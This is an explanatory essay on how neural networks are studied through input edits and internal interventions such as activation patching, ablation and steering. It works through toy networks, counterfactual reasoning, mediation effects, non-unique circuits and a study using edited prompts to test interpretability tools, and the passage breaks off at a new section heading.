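# Input Edits and Internal Interventions as Evidence About How Neural Networks Work

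## A network that can be fully read, and two ways of experimenting on it

An artificial neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that encode an image or a text, multiplies, adds and thresholds them in many steps, and outputs numbers that encode an answer. An automatic training procedure, not a programmer, sets the constants in this calculation, which are called weights. So a network that works well comes with no explanation of how it works. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to provide one.

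Researchers run two kinds of experiment on neural networks. They can change the input and run the network again, or they can stop a run partway, overwrite some of the numbers inside, and let the remaining steps continue from there. Even when every number in the network can be inspected, the two kinds of experiment answer different questions, and a claim about how the network works can seem well supported by one and doubtful given the other.

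### What happens in one run

A forward pass, or run, is one pass from input to output. An activation is any number the network computes during a run, or a vector of such numbers. The network computes activations in layers. In the simplest design, each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and applies a fixed function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An activation state is the joint value of several activations, such as all those in one layer.

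Most language models use a design known as the transformer. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token, to which every layer adds something. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out the step for a model with 7 billion parameters. In simplified notation it is

z′ = z + a + m

Here z is the vector before the layer and z′ the vector after it. The term a is the output of the layer's attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m is the output of a small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all previous layers. It has hundreds of dimensions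 in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and all layers pass information to one another through it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last token into one score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

### The weights as the equations of a causal model

Statisticians describe cause and effect with structural causal models. In such a model, some variables get their values from outside, and an equation determines each of the others. An arrow runs from each variable to those whose equations include it. In medicine or economics, researchers have to infer the arrows and equations from data, and there is always a risk that an unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones.

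A neural network is already a causal model. The prompt is its external input, equations determine the activations and the output, and the weights are constants in those equations. McGrath and colleagues make this point in a heading, "the compute graph is the causal graph". In a causal model, an intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a constant, and the remaining equations then determine everything downstream.

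*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small numerical example of a network that computes a logical function. On the input [0, 1], its two hidden activations are −0.34 and 0.94, and its output is −1.2, which counts as false. Overwriting the first hidden activation with 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which counts as true. An input and an intervention together determine every value in the network.

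A post from the Stanford AI Lab points out that supplying an input is also an intervention, but on the input variable. Unlike an internal intervention, it leaves all the network's own equations unchanged.

This causal model is fully observed, because everything that affects the output is a number in the program that the researcher can print. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, explains how unusual this is compared with studying brains. A neuroscientist gets noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons and soon loses access to them. A network researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of stimuli, knows the strength of every connection, and can send colleagues an exact copy of the network.

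The network is also deterministic, though not perfectly so in practice. Chatbots give varying answers to the same question mainly because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Setting the temperature to 0 removes that source of variation by making the software always take the top-scoring token. Yet Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

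The cause was rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. The server's software varied that order depending on how many requests it was handling at once. With routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

Variation between runs is less of a concern for a single researcher on a single machine. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model twice on the same sequences, one sequence at a time, and the top token never changed in 32,640 predictions. Running the sequences in batches of 32 changed the top token in 62 predictions, all of them near-ties between the two leading tokens. So if the run conditions stay the same, any difference between two runs comes from what the experimenter changed. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds that sampling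 prompts and interventions and generalising from the sample reintroduces chance. Researchers who do this need error bars.

### Experiments on one pair of sentences

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two unfinished sentences, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A model that has learned where these landmarks are completes the first with "Rome" and the second with "Paris".

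An *input edit* swaps one word for the other and reruns the unmodified network. The answer changes from Rome to Paris, and so, potentially, does every activation from the landmark's name onwards. (The activations at "The" stay as they were, since attention only looks back.)

*Activation patching*, which some papers call an interchange intervention, uses both sentences. In the source run, the researcher runs the model on the Louvre sentence and saves its activations. In the base run, the researcher runs the model on the Colosseum sentence but overwrites one chosen set of activations, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved values. Later layers compute as usual. If the logit for Paris rises and the one for Rome falls, those activations carry some information about which landmark the sentence names. The researcher repeats this for every layer. The source sentence determines which difference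 the experiment tests. For example, activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" change the language but not the landmark. *Whole-state patching* copies the entire activation vector at some place in the network instead of a chosen part.

*Ablation* removes an activation's contribution by overwriting it with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its value on an unrelated input. It is less precise, because an activation may also carry other information, such as that the text is English or that it states a fact, and ablation removes all of it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for most activations.

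*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes the point precise with a scale for a single activation and a pair of prompts. The activation's value on the base prompt is +1, its value on the partner prompt is −1, and the midpoint, where the difference between the prompts is gone, is 0. Patching from the partner always sets the activation to −1, but the result of zeroing depends on its values on the two prompts. Suppose the activation is 2 on the base prompt and 6 on its partner. The midpoint is then 4, and an activation of zero is +2 on the scale, so zeroing, which is meant to remove the activation, doubles the signal that marks the base prompt.

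*Steering* adds a vector to the activations instead of replacing them, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), early work took v from the difference between activations on two opposing prompts, and later work averaged many such differences for a steadier direction. With the landmark pair, v would be the Louvre activations minus the Colosseum ones. α can exceed 1. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which pushes models from one language towards another, scales v to the average distance between the two languages and allows strengths up to 30.

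Researchers also combine the techniques. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) uses patching to find the layer that matters most for a behaviour, then takes its steering vector from that layer.

Patching, ablation and steering are all *internal interventions*. They can put a network into activation states that it would not reach on its own, which an input edit never does. A very small network is enough to show why this matters.

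### Three networks that agree on every input

Let the input x be 0 or 1, and let the network have two hidden activations that both copy it, h1 = h2 = x. Now take three versions that differ only in the last step:

- Network A computes y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1).
- Network B computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2).
- Network C computes y = h1 + 5·ReLU(h2 − h1).

When x = 0, both hidden activations are 0, and the outputs are ReLU(−1) = 0 for A, 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 for B, and 0 + 5·0 = 0 for C. When x = 1, both hidden activations are 1, and the outputs are ReLU(1) = 1 for A, 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 for B, and 1 + 5·0 = 1 for C. All three networks therefore have the same hidden activations and outputs, with y = x, so recording these values for every input would not distinguish the networks.

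When we patch h2 in the base run, where x = 0, h1 stays at 0 and h2 takes the value 1 from the source run. A then outputs ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, and B outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 1) = 1. C outputs 0 + 5·ReLU(1 − 0) = 5, which it never outputs for any input without patching.

| Run | State (h1, h2) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, no intervention | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1, no intervention | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
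| x = 0, with h2 from the x = 1 run | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| x = 1, with h2 from the x = 0 run | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On these four states, A is an AND gate and B is an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda use such gates to warn that the direction of a patch matters, and the table shows this. Copying a single 1 into the x = 0 run switches on the OR and leaves the AND at 0. Copying a single 0 into the x = 1 run switches off the AND and leaves the OR at 1. The second patch also fails to separate B from C. So does zeroing h2, which has no effect at x = 0 and produces the state (1, 0) at x = 1. Copying h1 and h2 together reproduces the other ordinary run, so it separates nothing here.

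The patches that do distinguish the networks rely on the internal states (0, 1) and (1, 0), which no input produces. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) defines the set of all internal activation vectors that some input produces. The members of this set are the *reachable states*, and the toy network has two, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Bleher warns that setting activations to zero by hand takes a network out of this set, and proposes changing the input until the chosen neurons become inactive, then letting the unchanged network compute the rest. This doesn't work for h2 alone in the toy network, because no input lowers h2 while keeping h1 high.

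It matters that x can only be 0 or 1. If x could be 0.5, the three networks would return 0, 1 and 0.5, and an input edit would tell them apart. Prompts have a similar restriction, because their tokens come from a finite list. Even if x could be any real number, h1 would still equal h2, so no input could set (h1, h2) to (0, 1).

Network C's second term is a *hidden pathway*, a part that is inactive on natural inputs and becomes active under an intervention. The network is less contrived than it may seem, because McGrath and colleagues needed something similar to describe a real language model, in which knocking out one attention layer made a later one contribute more and partly compensate for the loss. Their toy model is y = x + f, where f is zero while x has the value the input gives it and supplies the missing amount when someone overwrites x.

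It is less clear whether real models contain switches of this kind. Ahmad and colleagues weakened a few key neurons in four language models by graded amounts. Of the 81 downstream directions they tracked, 68 responded roughly linearly. We would expect this from parts that are also active when the model runs normally, not from parts that switch on only when something breaks.

### Why anyone experiments on a known formula

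We can see how A, B and C differ by reading their formulas, without patching. A large language model's formula is available in the same sense. McGrath and colleagues observe that researchers know this causal model with complete certainty, down to each parameter, but that its parameters are enormous in number and have no obvious meaning.

The residual stream makes the network even harder to understand. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, so there are too few coordinates for each neuron to have its own. A reader can follow the arithmetic for a given prompt correctly at every step, but according to the Stanford AI Lab post, this does not answer the questions people actually have, such as whether the model is safe to deploy. To answer those, they need a short description that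 is still true of the network.

Experiments can test candidates for such a description. The Stanford post describes a hypothetical network that adds three numbers without error, and a guess that one hidden activation holds the sum of the first two. To test the guess, the experimenter runs the network on [4, 5, 6] and saves that activation, which should represent 9. The experimenter then runs the network on [1, 3, 5] and replaces the same activation with the saved value. If the guess is right, the output is 9 + 5 = 14. An output of 14 is one piece of evidence for the guess, which must also pass the same test on other pairs of inputs. Checking the network's sums alone can't test the guess, because they would be correct whichever way the network added.

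Bleher notes that intervening on a single neuron reveals a causal link to everything downstream, which only reproduces the wiring diagram. It is more informative to ask how large an effect is, in which direction it goes and on which inputs it occurs. Ordinary inputs are poorly suited to answering these questions because they change many things at once. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre changes the building, city, country and spelling, along with many activations in every layer. In the toy network, h1 and h2 always change together, so no set of inputs can show what h2 contributes by itself. Overwriting h2 alone can show this, but only by putting the network in a state like (0, 1), which no input produces.

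## What question each experiment answers

In toy network C, patching h2 to 1 in the x = 0 run gives an output of 5. Changing the input to 1 also makes h2 equal to 1, but gives an output of 1. Both results are correct because the question "what if h2 had been 1?" can mean either changing h2 while the input stays at 0, or changing the input so that h2 becomes 1.

### Keep the input or keep the equations

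Philosophers debated this ambiguity long before researchers began patching networks. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) explains that in a deterministic world, the laws and the background conditions together fix everything that happens. So an event could have gone differently only if a law had failed or the background conditions had been different. An *interventional counterfactual* keeps the background conditions and overrides the equation for one variable. A *backtracking counterfactual* keeps all the equations and changes the background conditions, preferably by as little as possible, so that the variable takes the required value.

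Their firing-squad example shows that the two versions can give opposite answers. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would still have died if the first rifleman had not shot. In the interventional version, the order and the signal stay as they were, and the first rifleman doesn't shoot for some other reason, such as a jammed rifle. The second rifleman still shoots, and the prisoner dies. In the backtracking version, the first rifleman doesn't shoot because the captain gives no signal, and the captain gives no signal because the court gives no order. The second rifleman doesn't shoot either, and the prisoner lives. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to backtrack when thinking about the causes of the imagined event, but mostly did not when thinking about its effects.

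In a neural network, the background condition is the input. For the run with x = 0, we can ask what the output would have been if h2 had been 1. Patching h2 to 1 while keeping x = 0 gives the interventional answer, which is different for each of the three toy networks. The backtracking answer comes from changing the input to x = 1, the only input that gives h2 = 1, and the output is then 1 in all three networks.

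That agreement follows from a general result. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two causal models have the same backtracking counterfactuals if they assign the same values to all their variables under every background condition, even if their equations differ. For example, if two variables always have equal values, the backtracking counterfactuals are the same whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or both copy something else.

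Bleher's ablations lower a neuron's activation by changing the input. One test case was a hand-built network that sorts points in the plane into quadrants. Two of its first-layer neurons detect the signs of the coordinates in a given quadrant, and a later neuron represents the quadrant. At the weakest suppression, the ablations showed links in both directions between the later neuron and the two earlier ones. The later neuron has no causal influence on the earlier ones, but an input that makes it less active also makes them less active. The method is therefore useful for finding neurons that represent the same thing, but it doesn't show which neuron influences which.

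Backtracking questions can also have no answer. For example, no input produces h2 = 1 while h1 stays at 0, so the question of what would have happened in that state has no backtracking answer, although a researcher can always impose the state by intervention. Other backtracking questions have more than one answer. Let a = u₁, b = a + u₂ and c = a + b + u₃, and suppose that a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, so the background values are u₁ = 1, u₂ = 1 and u₃ = −1. If we ask what c would have been had b been 3, overriding b gives c = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking gives 3 if only u₂ changes, 4 if only u₁ changes, and 3.5 if u₁ and u₂ each increase by 0.5.

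To choose among these, a researcher has to say which changes count as small. For a network, the task is to find the input x′ that

minimises d(x′, x) subject to h(x′) = h*,

where d measures distance between inputs and h* is the activation value in question. With the predicted label in place of the activation, this is the usual recipe for explaining a classifier's decision by the nearest input that would have got a different label. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) build a general method of this kind in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*. When they ask it for a brighter version of a handwritten digit, the result is also thicker, because brightness and thickness go together in their data.

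An input edit is an ordinary intervention on the prompt and leaves all of the network's equations in place. The interventional and backtracking answers to "what would the model have answered if the prompt had named the Louvre?" are therefore the same. Rerunning the model on the edited prompt becomes a backtracking experiment only when a researcher uses it to answer a question about the network's internals, such as "what if this activation had had its Louvre value?" The rerun gives that activation its Louvre value, but it does the same to every other activation.

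### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis is the branch of causal inference that divides an effect according to the routes it takes. Its terms make the difference between an input edit and a patch exact. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure a language model's output by z, the logit of the source run's answer minus the logit of the base run's answer. For the landmark sentences, z is the logit of Paris minus the logit of Rome. Write x_b and x_s for the base and source inputs, and z(x; S ← x′) for the output when the network runs on x while a set of activations S takes its values from the run on x′. Then:

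- the total effect is T = z(x_s) − z(x_b)
- the indirect effect through S is G(S) = z(x_b; S ← x_s) − z(x_b)
- the direct effect, which bypasses S, is D(S) = z(x_s; S ← x_b) − z(x_b)

An input edit measures T. Patching S into the base run measures G(S). Changing the input while holding S at its base values measures D(S).

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) gives an everyday example of the direct effect. An applicant's gender may affect a loan decision through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. Someone who considers only the salary route legitimate can isolate it by changing gender while holding perceived reliability at its actual value.

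It is tempting to assume that T = G(S) + D(S). This holds if the output simply adds up contributions from separate routes, as in y = (h1 + h2)/2, where T = 1 and each of the other effects is 0.5. It fails when the routes interact. The toy networks, with x = 0 as the base run, x = 1 as the source run and y as the output, show how badly:

| Network | T | G(h2) | D(h2) | G(h1 and h2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
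| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In A, each route does nothing without the other, so the indirect and direct effects through and around h2 are both zero, although the input has an effect of 1. In B, either route is enough, and the two effects sum to 2. In C they sum to 6. The equation that always holds is

T = D(S) − [z(x_s; S ← x_b) − z(x_s)].

The bracketed term is the effect of patching in the other direction, from the base run into the source run. So if one layer carries 60% of the effect, the other routes don't necessarily carry 40%.

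### Patching everything that matters gives the total effect

In the last column of the table, all three networks agree, and the value equals T. This happens for every *complete cut*, a set of activations through which everything that differs between the two inputs must pass to reach the output. The proof takes a few lines. Let K be a complete cut and h_K its activations. Apart from h_K, the output depends only on things that the two runs share, such as the weights and the token positions. Call these s. Then for some function F,

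z(x_b) = F(h_K(x_b), s) and z(x_s) = F(h_K(x_s), s).

Patching K replaces h_K(x_b) with h_K(x_s) and leaves s alone. The output is therefore F(h_K(x_s), s) = z(x_s), and

G(K) = z(x_s) − z(x_b) = T.

In network C, h1 and h2 together form a complete cut. Patching both into the x = 0 run gives 1 + 5·ReLU(1 − 1) = 1, the same output as for x = 1. h2 alone is not a complete cut because h1 still carries the old input to the output, so patching only h2 can give 5.

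Tanyel and Ayvaz identify two kinds of complete cut in a transformer. One is the residual stream at every token position after one layer, provided that the two prompts have the same number of tokens and the tokens line up. The tokens don't line up if the tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into more tokens than "Louvre". The other is the residual stream at the last position after the last layer, because only the conversion into logits follows it.

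Most published patching experiments replace less than a whole layer, often a single position. Tanyel and Ayvaz's main example uses a pair of movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at an early layer of a small Qwen model moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. A partial patch can also have an effect larger than the total effect, T. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and verb positions produced 120.3% of T at one layer and 121.7% at the next. This happened in only one of the seven models, and the excess is tiny compared with that of network C.

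Patching a complete cut gives the same output as running the source prompt, so it adds nothing to an input edit. Patching can add information only when it replaces less than a complete cut, and the later layers then receive a mixture of activations from two runs.

### Pearl's ladder and the single prompt

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder. *Association* concerns which values tend to occur together, *intervention* concerns what happens when someone changes a variable, and *counterfactuals* concern what would have happened in one case if a variable had been different. The equations for a, b and c above give a different result on each rung when b = 3, assuming the background values u₁, u₂ and u₃ vary independently around zero with equal spread. Among cases where b is 3, a averages 1.5 and c averages 4.5. If someone sets b to 3 in randomly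 chosen cases, a averages 0 and c averages 3. In the single case where a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, setting b to 3 leaves a at 1 and makes c exactly 3.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that activation patching reaches only the second rung of Pearl's causal ladder. Patching can show that overwriting some activations changes behaviour on average over a set of prompts, but they think it does not show what the model would have done on a particular prompt. They rely on Pearl's three-step recipe for counterfactuals: infer the background conditions from what happened (abduction), override the variable (action), and compute the consequences with the background held fixed (prediction). They write that patching performs the action but "lacks the structural model" for the other two steps.

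For raw activations, a patched run seems to answer a counterfactual question. Abduction, the step of inferring background conditions, is hard in medicine because nobody knows all of a patient's background conditions, and a doctor can't treat the same patient in the same state twice. In a network run, the background condition is the prompt, which the researcher typed, and the structural model is the program. As Asiaee's formulation makes explicit, the input and the intervention determine everything else. Continuing the run after the patch is the prediction step, so its result is the counterfactual answer. If the output is sampled text, the random draws are also background conditions, and the researcher has to reuse them.

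In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have answered if layer 5 had taken the values it has for "The Colosseum is in". In their notation, each layer depends only on the one before, so the prompt can affect the output only through layer 5. The answer must therefore be whatever the model outputs for the Colosseum prompt, and there is no need to run the patch. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers, but the two always coincide for a specified change to raw activations on one known prompt.

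Necessity has been classified as a third-rung, or counterfactual, claim: without these activations, the output on this prompt would have been different. One ablation can test that claim, but only once "without" is defined. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. Each ablation correctly answers a different counterfactual question, so "necessary" is ambiguous unless the ablation is specified.

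A test of necessity can also miss a cause that has a backup. In a standard example that Halpern and Pass discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw was not necessary, yet most people would call it the cause. Their definition of a cause handles this by holding some facts at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle, and if we hold that fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. Similarly, in a network, we can ablate a component while freezing the later components that would compensate for it. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model of self-repair, y = x + f, overwriting x with zero does lower the output if we hold f at zero.

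Joshi and colleagues' argument is stronger when the claim concerns a concept, as in "would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" The program has no variable for "recognised as harmful", so a researcher first needs a map τ from activations to values of the concept, and researchers disagree about such maps. Even with an agreed τ, the researcher must choose among many activation vectors h that satisfy τ(h) = "harmful", and the model may refuse for some of them and comply for others. Finding a steering vector that makes the model refuse does not answer the question because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, the vector may mix several concepts and other vectors may work equally well.

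The same problem affects input edits that target a concept, because an edit meant to change only harmfulness may also change tone and topic. A researcher can then easily argue in a circle, as Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* In their example, someone who believes that A causes B predicts that setting B to 5 won't change A. A colleague does something that makes B equal to 5, and A changes too. The believer replies that the colleague must also have intervened on A. If an action counts as an intervention on B only when A stays the same, the prediction is true by definition, even if B causes A. To avoid this, a researcher who edits a prompt or an activation has to say beforehand why the edit counts as a change to "harmfulness" and nothing else.

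Joshi and colleagues also estimated how often published claims go beyond the evidence. A language model, with human oversight, classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. If single-prompt patches counted as third-rung evidence, some of these claims would no longer go beyond the evidence. That change would not fix wording such as "encodes" or "the circuit", which the study also flags. "Encodes" depends on a map to a concept, and "the circuit" implies there is only one.

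### How many explanations fit the same experiments

Inputs and outputs alone don't determine the mechanism, since A, B and C all compute y = x. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether interventions would leave only one explanation, using networks small enough for them to list the candidates and check each one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

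The first step was to search for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can compute XOR by themselves. Each part was run with everything else removed, and 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly. The second step was to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. On average, 535.8 different assignments of gates were consistent with a circuit's activations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and, for each, searched for mappings from its intermediate results to neurons under which every interchange intervention changed the network's output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

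Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, presumably because less of the network was left over for each task.

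If two circuits in a network can each compute XOR alone, both claims are true and the network is redundant. The claims conflict only when someone calls one circuit *the* mechanism, which is how Méloux and colleagues frame the question. The network's weights are known, so the ambiguity is in the short description of the network. Stricter tests can reduce this ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every activation, including those outside the proposed circuit.

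Any test will leave some freedom in how to interpret a circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit has at least one perfect interpretation, the circuit itself, and that describing it more coarsely or finely produces others.

Results from networks with a handful of neurons may overstate the problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* checks for it in pre-trained language models from three families. For each natural-language question, it tests every subset of the group of neurons that an ordinary study would report as responsible for the answer. Alternative groups were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. So in real models, uniqueness seems to vary from answer to answer, and researchers can measure it.

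### Two meanings of "mechanism"

The experiments can't settle whether networks A, B and C have the same mechanism, because we already know every result they could give. The answer depends on whether a mechanism is what a network would do in every possible internal state or only what it does in the states that occur.

The first reason to count every possible state is that the three networks are different programs, which matters to anyone who modifies them. If an engineer removes h2 to save memory, A stops working, while B and C still give the right answers. Causal claims also seem to need the extra states, because we can't separate h2's contribution from h1's using only the two that occur. An analogy that Joshi and colleagues use to make a point about evidence also fits here. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference, but the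 difference exists even if no magnet ever comes near them.

On the other hand, people usually ask for a mechanism because they want to know why a network does what it does. Deleting the hidden pathway in network C would never change an output, so "C copies h1 to the output" is a complete account of everything C does. The report that h2 has an effect of 5 is correct, but it would mislead someone who wants to know why C answered 1. Training also scores a network only on runs that happen, so what the network would do in other states is an unchecked by-product.

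Even when limited to states that occur, the mechanism includes more than input-output behaviour. The ReLU in the last step of A outputs 0 when x = 0 and 1 when x = 1. The one in B outputs 1 when x = 0 and 0 when x = 1, and the one in C outputs 0 for both inputs. A researcher can read these values from ordinary runs and see three different calculations. Ordinary runs don't show that A would act as an AND gate and B as an OR gate.

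Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that intervening on a real network may activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an explanation found this way can still predict and control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think the two sides have different goals, and that the disagreement is resolved once each side states what its explanation is for. That seems right when the goal is prediction and control. But if someone claims that the pathway is also active on ordinary prompts, the disagreement is factual.

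Anyone who limits the mechanism to states that occur also has to say which inputs count. If x can also be 0.5, the three networks no longer give the same outputs, though the simple account of C, that it copies h1, still holds. Nobody can list all the prompts that users might type into a language model, so researchers have to try inputs to find out which internal states occur.

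## Experiments that change the input

Input edits require only the ability to send prompts to a model, not access to its activations. Even an odd edited prompt produces internal states that the model can reach through its input. The hard part is choosing an edit whose result answers the question.

### From one word to a rate

The simplest design is a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one respect, like the Colosseum and Louvre sentences. A related design removes a cue. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and then the same questions without it. A model that answers B with the cue might have answered B anyway, so only the comparison shows whether the cue mattered.

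Because chatbots sample their tokens at random, one response to each prompt is weak evidence. The effect of an edit is the difference between two rates, both of which have to be estimated. If the true rate is near 50%, an estimate from 30 responses has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 13 points. A change of 50 points is then very unlikely to be due to chance, but a change of 15 points could easily be. The cue experiment used only ten responses per prompt, which raises the standard error of the difference to about 22 points.

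Setting the temperature to 0 avoids random sampling but hides smaller effects. For example, an edit that raises an answer's probability from 10% to 45% may leave the top-scoring answer unchanged.

### CHIVE

A planted cue tests only a cause that the researcher already had in mind. Karvonen and colleagues also built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline that looks for causes nobody planted. Anthropic announced it in August 2026.

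In the runs that produced the evaluation data, the target model answered each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. About 91% of the prompt pool came from real conversations with chatbots. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of them. For each case, it wrote a yes-or-no question to check whether a single response showed the behaviour. The wording of the question then stayed fixed, so nobody could redefine the behaviour after seeing the effect of an edit.

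An agent then investigated the cause with 5 to 15 edits, or roughly 10 to 15 in the evaluation runs. It sampled 30 new responses for each edit, and a separate model answered the fixed question about each response. A judge scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues kept investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10, at a cost of about $1.90 each.

One investigation concerned a coding error by the model Gemma-3-27B. A user's script contained a function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With max = 10 and min = 2, the rounded product is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters a and b. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered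 the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

Testing several names gives stronger evidence than a single edit would. Renaming "max" and "min" to a and b also shortens them, but "multiplier" and "offset", which are longer than the originals, had the same effect.

### Tools that read activations did not help predict the result

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test interpretability tools. They turned each experiment into a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 points. The claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. A language model, acting as the predictor, read the original conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true.

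Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in words. A *sparse autoencoder* splits an activation into a small number of active features, each with a short label.

The table gives the scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma. A score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

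| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool worked better than reading the conversation, and two made Gemini perform clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Varying the number of calls or the number of token positions per call didn't help either.

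The tool outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated such a link for 3. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that the default didn't matter, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

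The result does not test activation patching, because the three tools only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded patching and steering, because a predictor that could change the prompt or the activations could run something close to the experiment whose outcome it was supposed to predict.

Karvonen and colleagues note other limits on the result. A clean edit could reveal the cause of every behaviour they tested, but people most need interpretability tools when no such edit exists. Nobody knows the best achievable score, since some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the edit. The failure could mean that activations don't contain the causal relationship, that the tools don't bring it out, or that the predictors used the tools badly. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues add that more sophisticated behaviour might have clearer internal representations.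 They still consider the result discouraging for harder cases, and recommend checking causal claims from such tools by changing the prompt or the activations.

Models can learn to predict how edits to their input will change their behaviour. After training on tens of thousands of claims, two Qwen models predicted these changes much better than before, including for planted cues, which the training had not covered. This ability doesn't seem to depend on special knowledge of themselves. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did.

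### When changing one concept should change others

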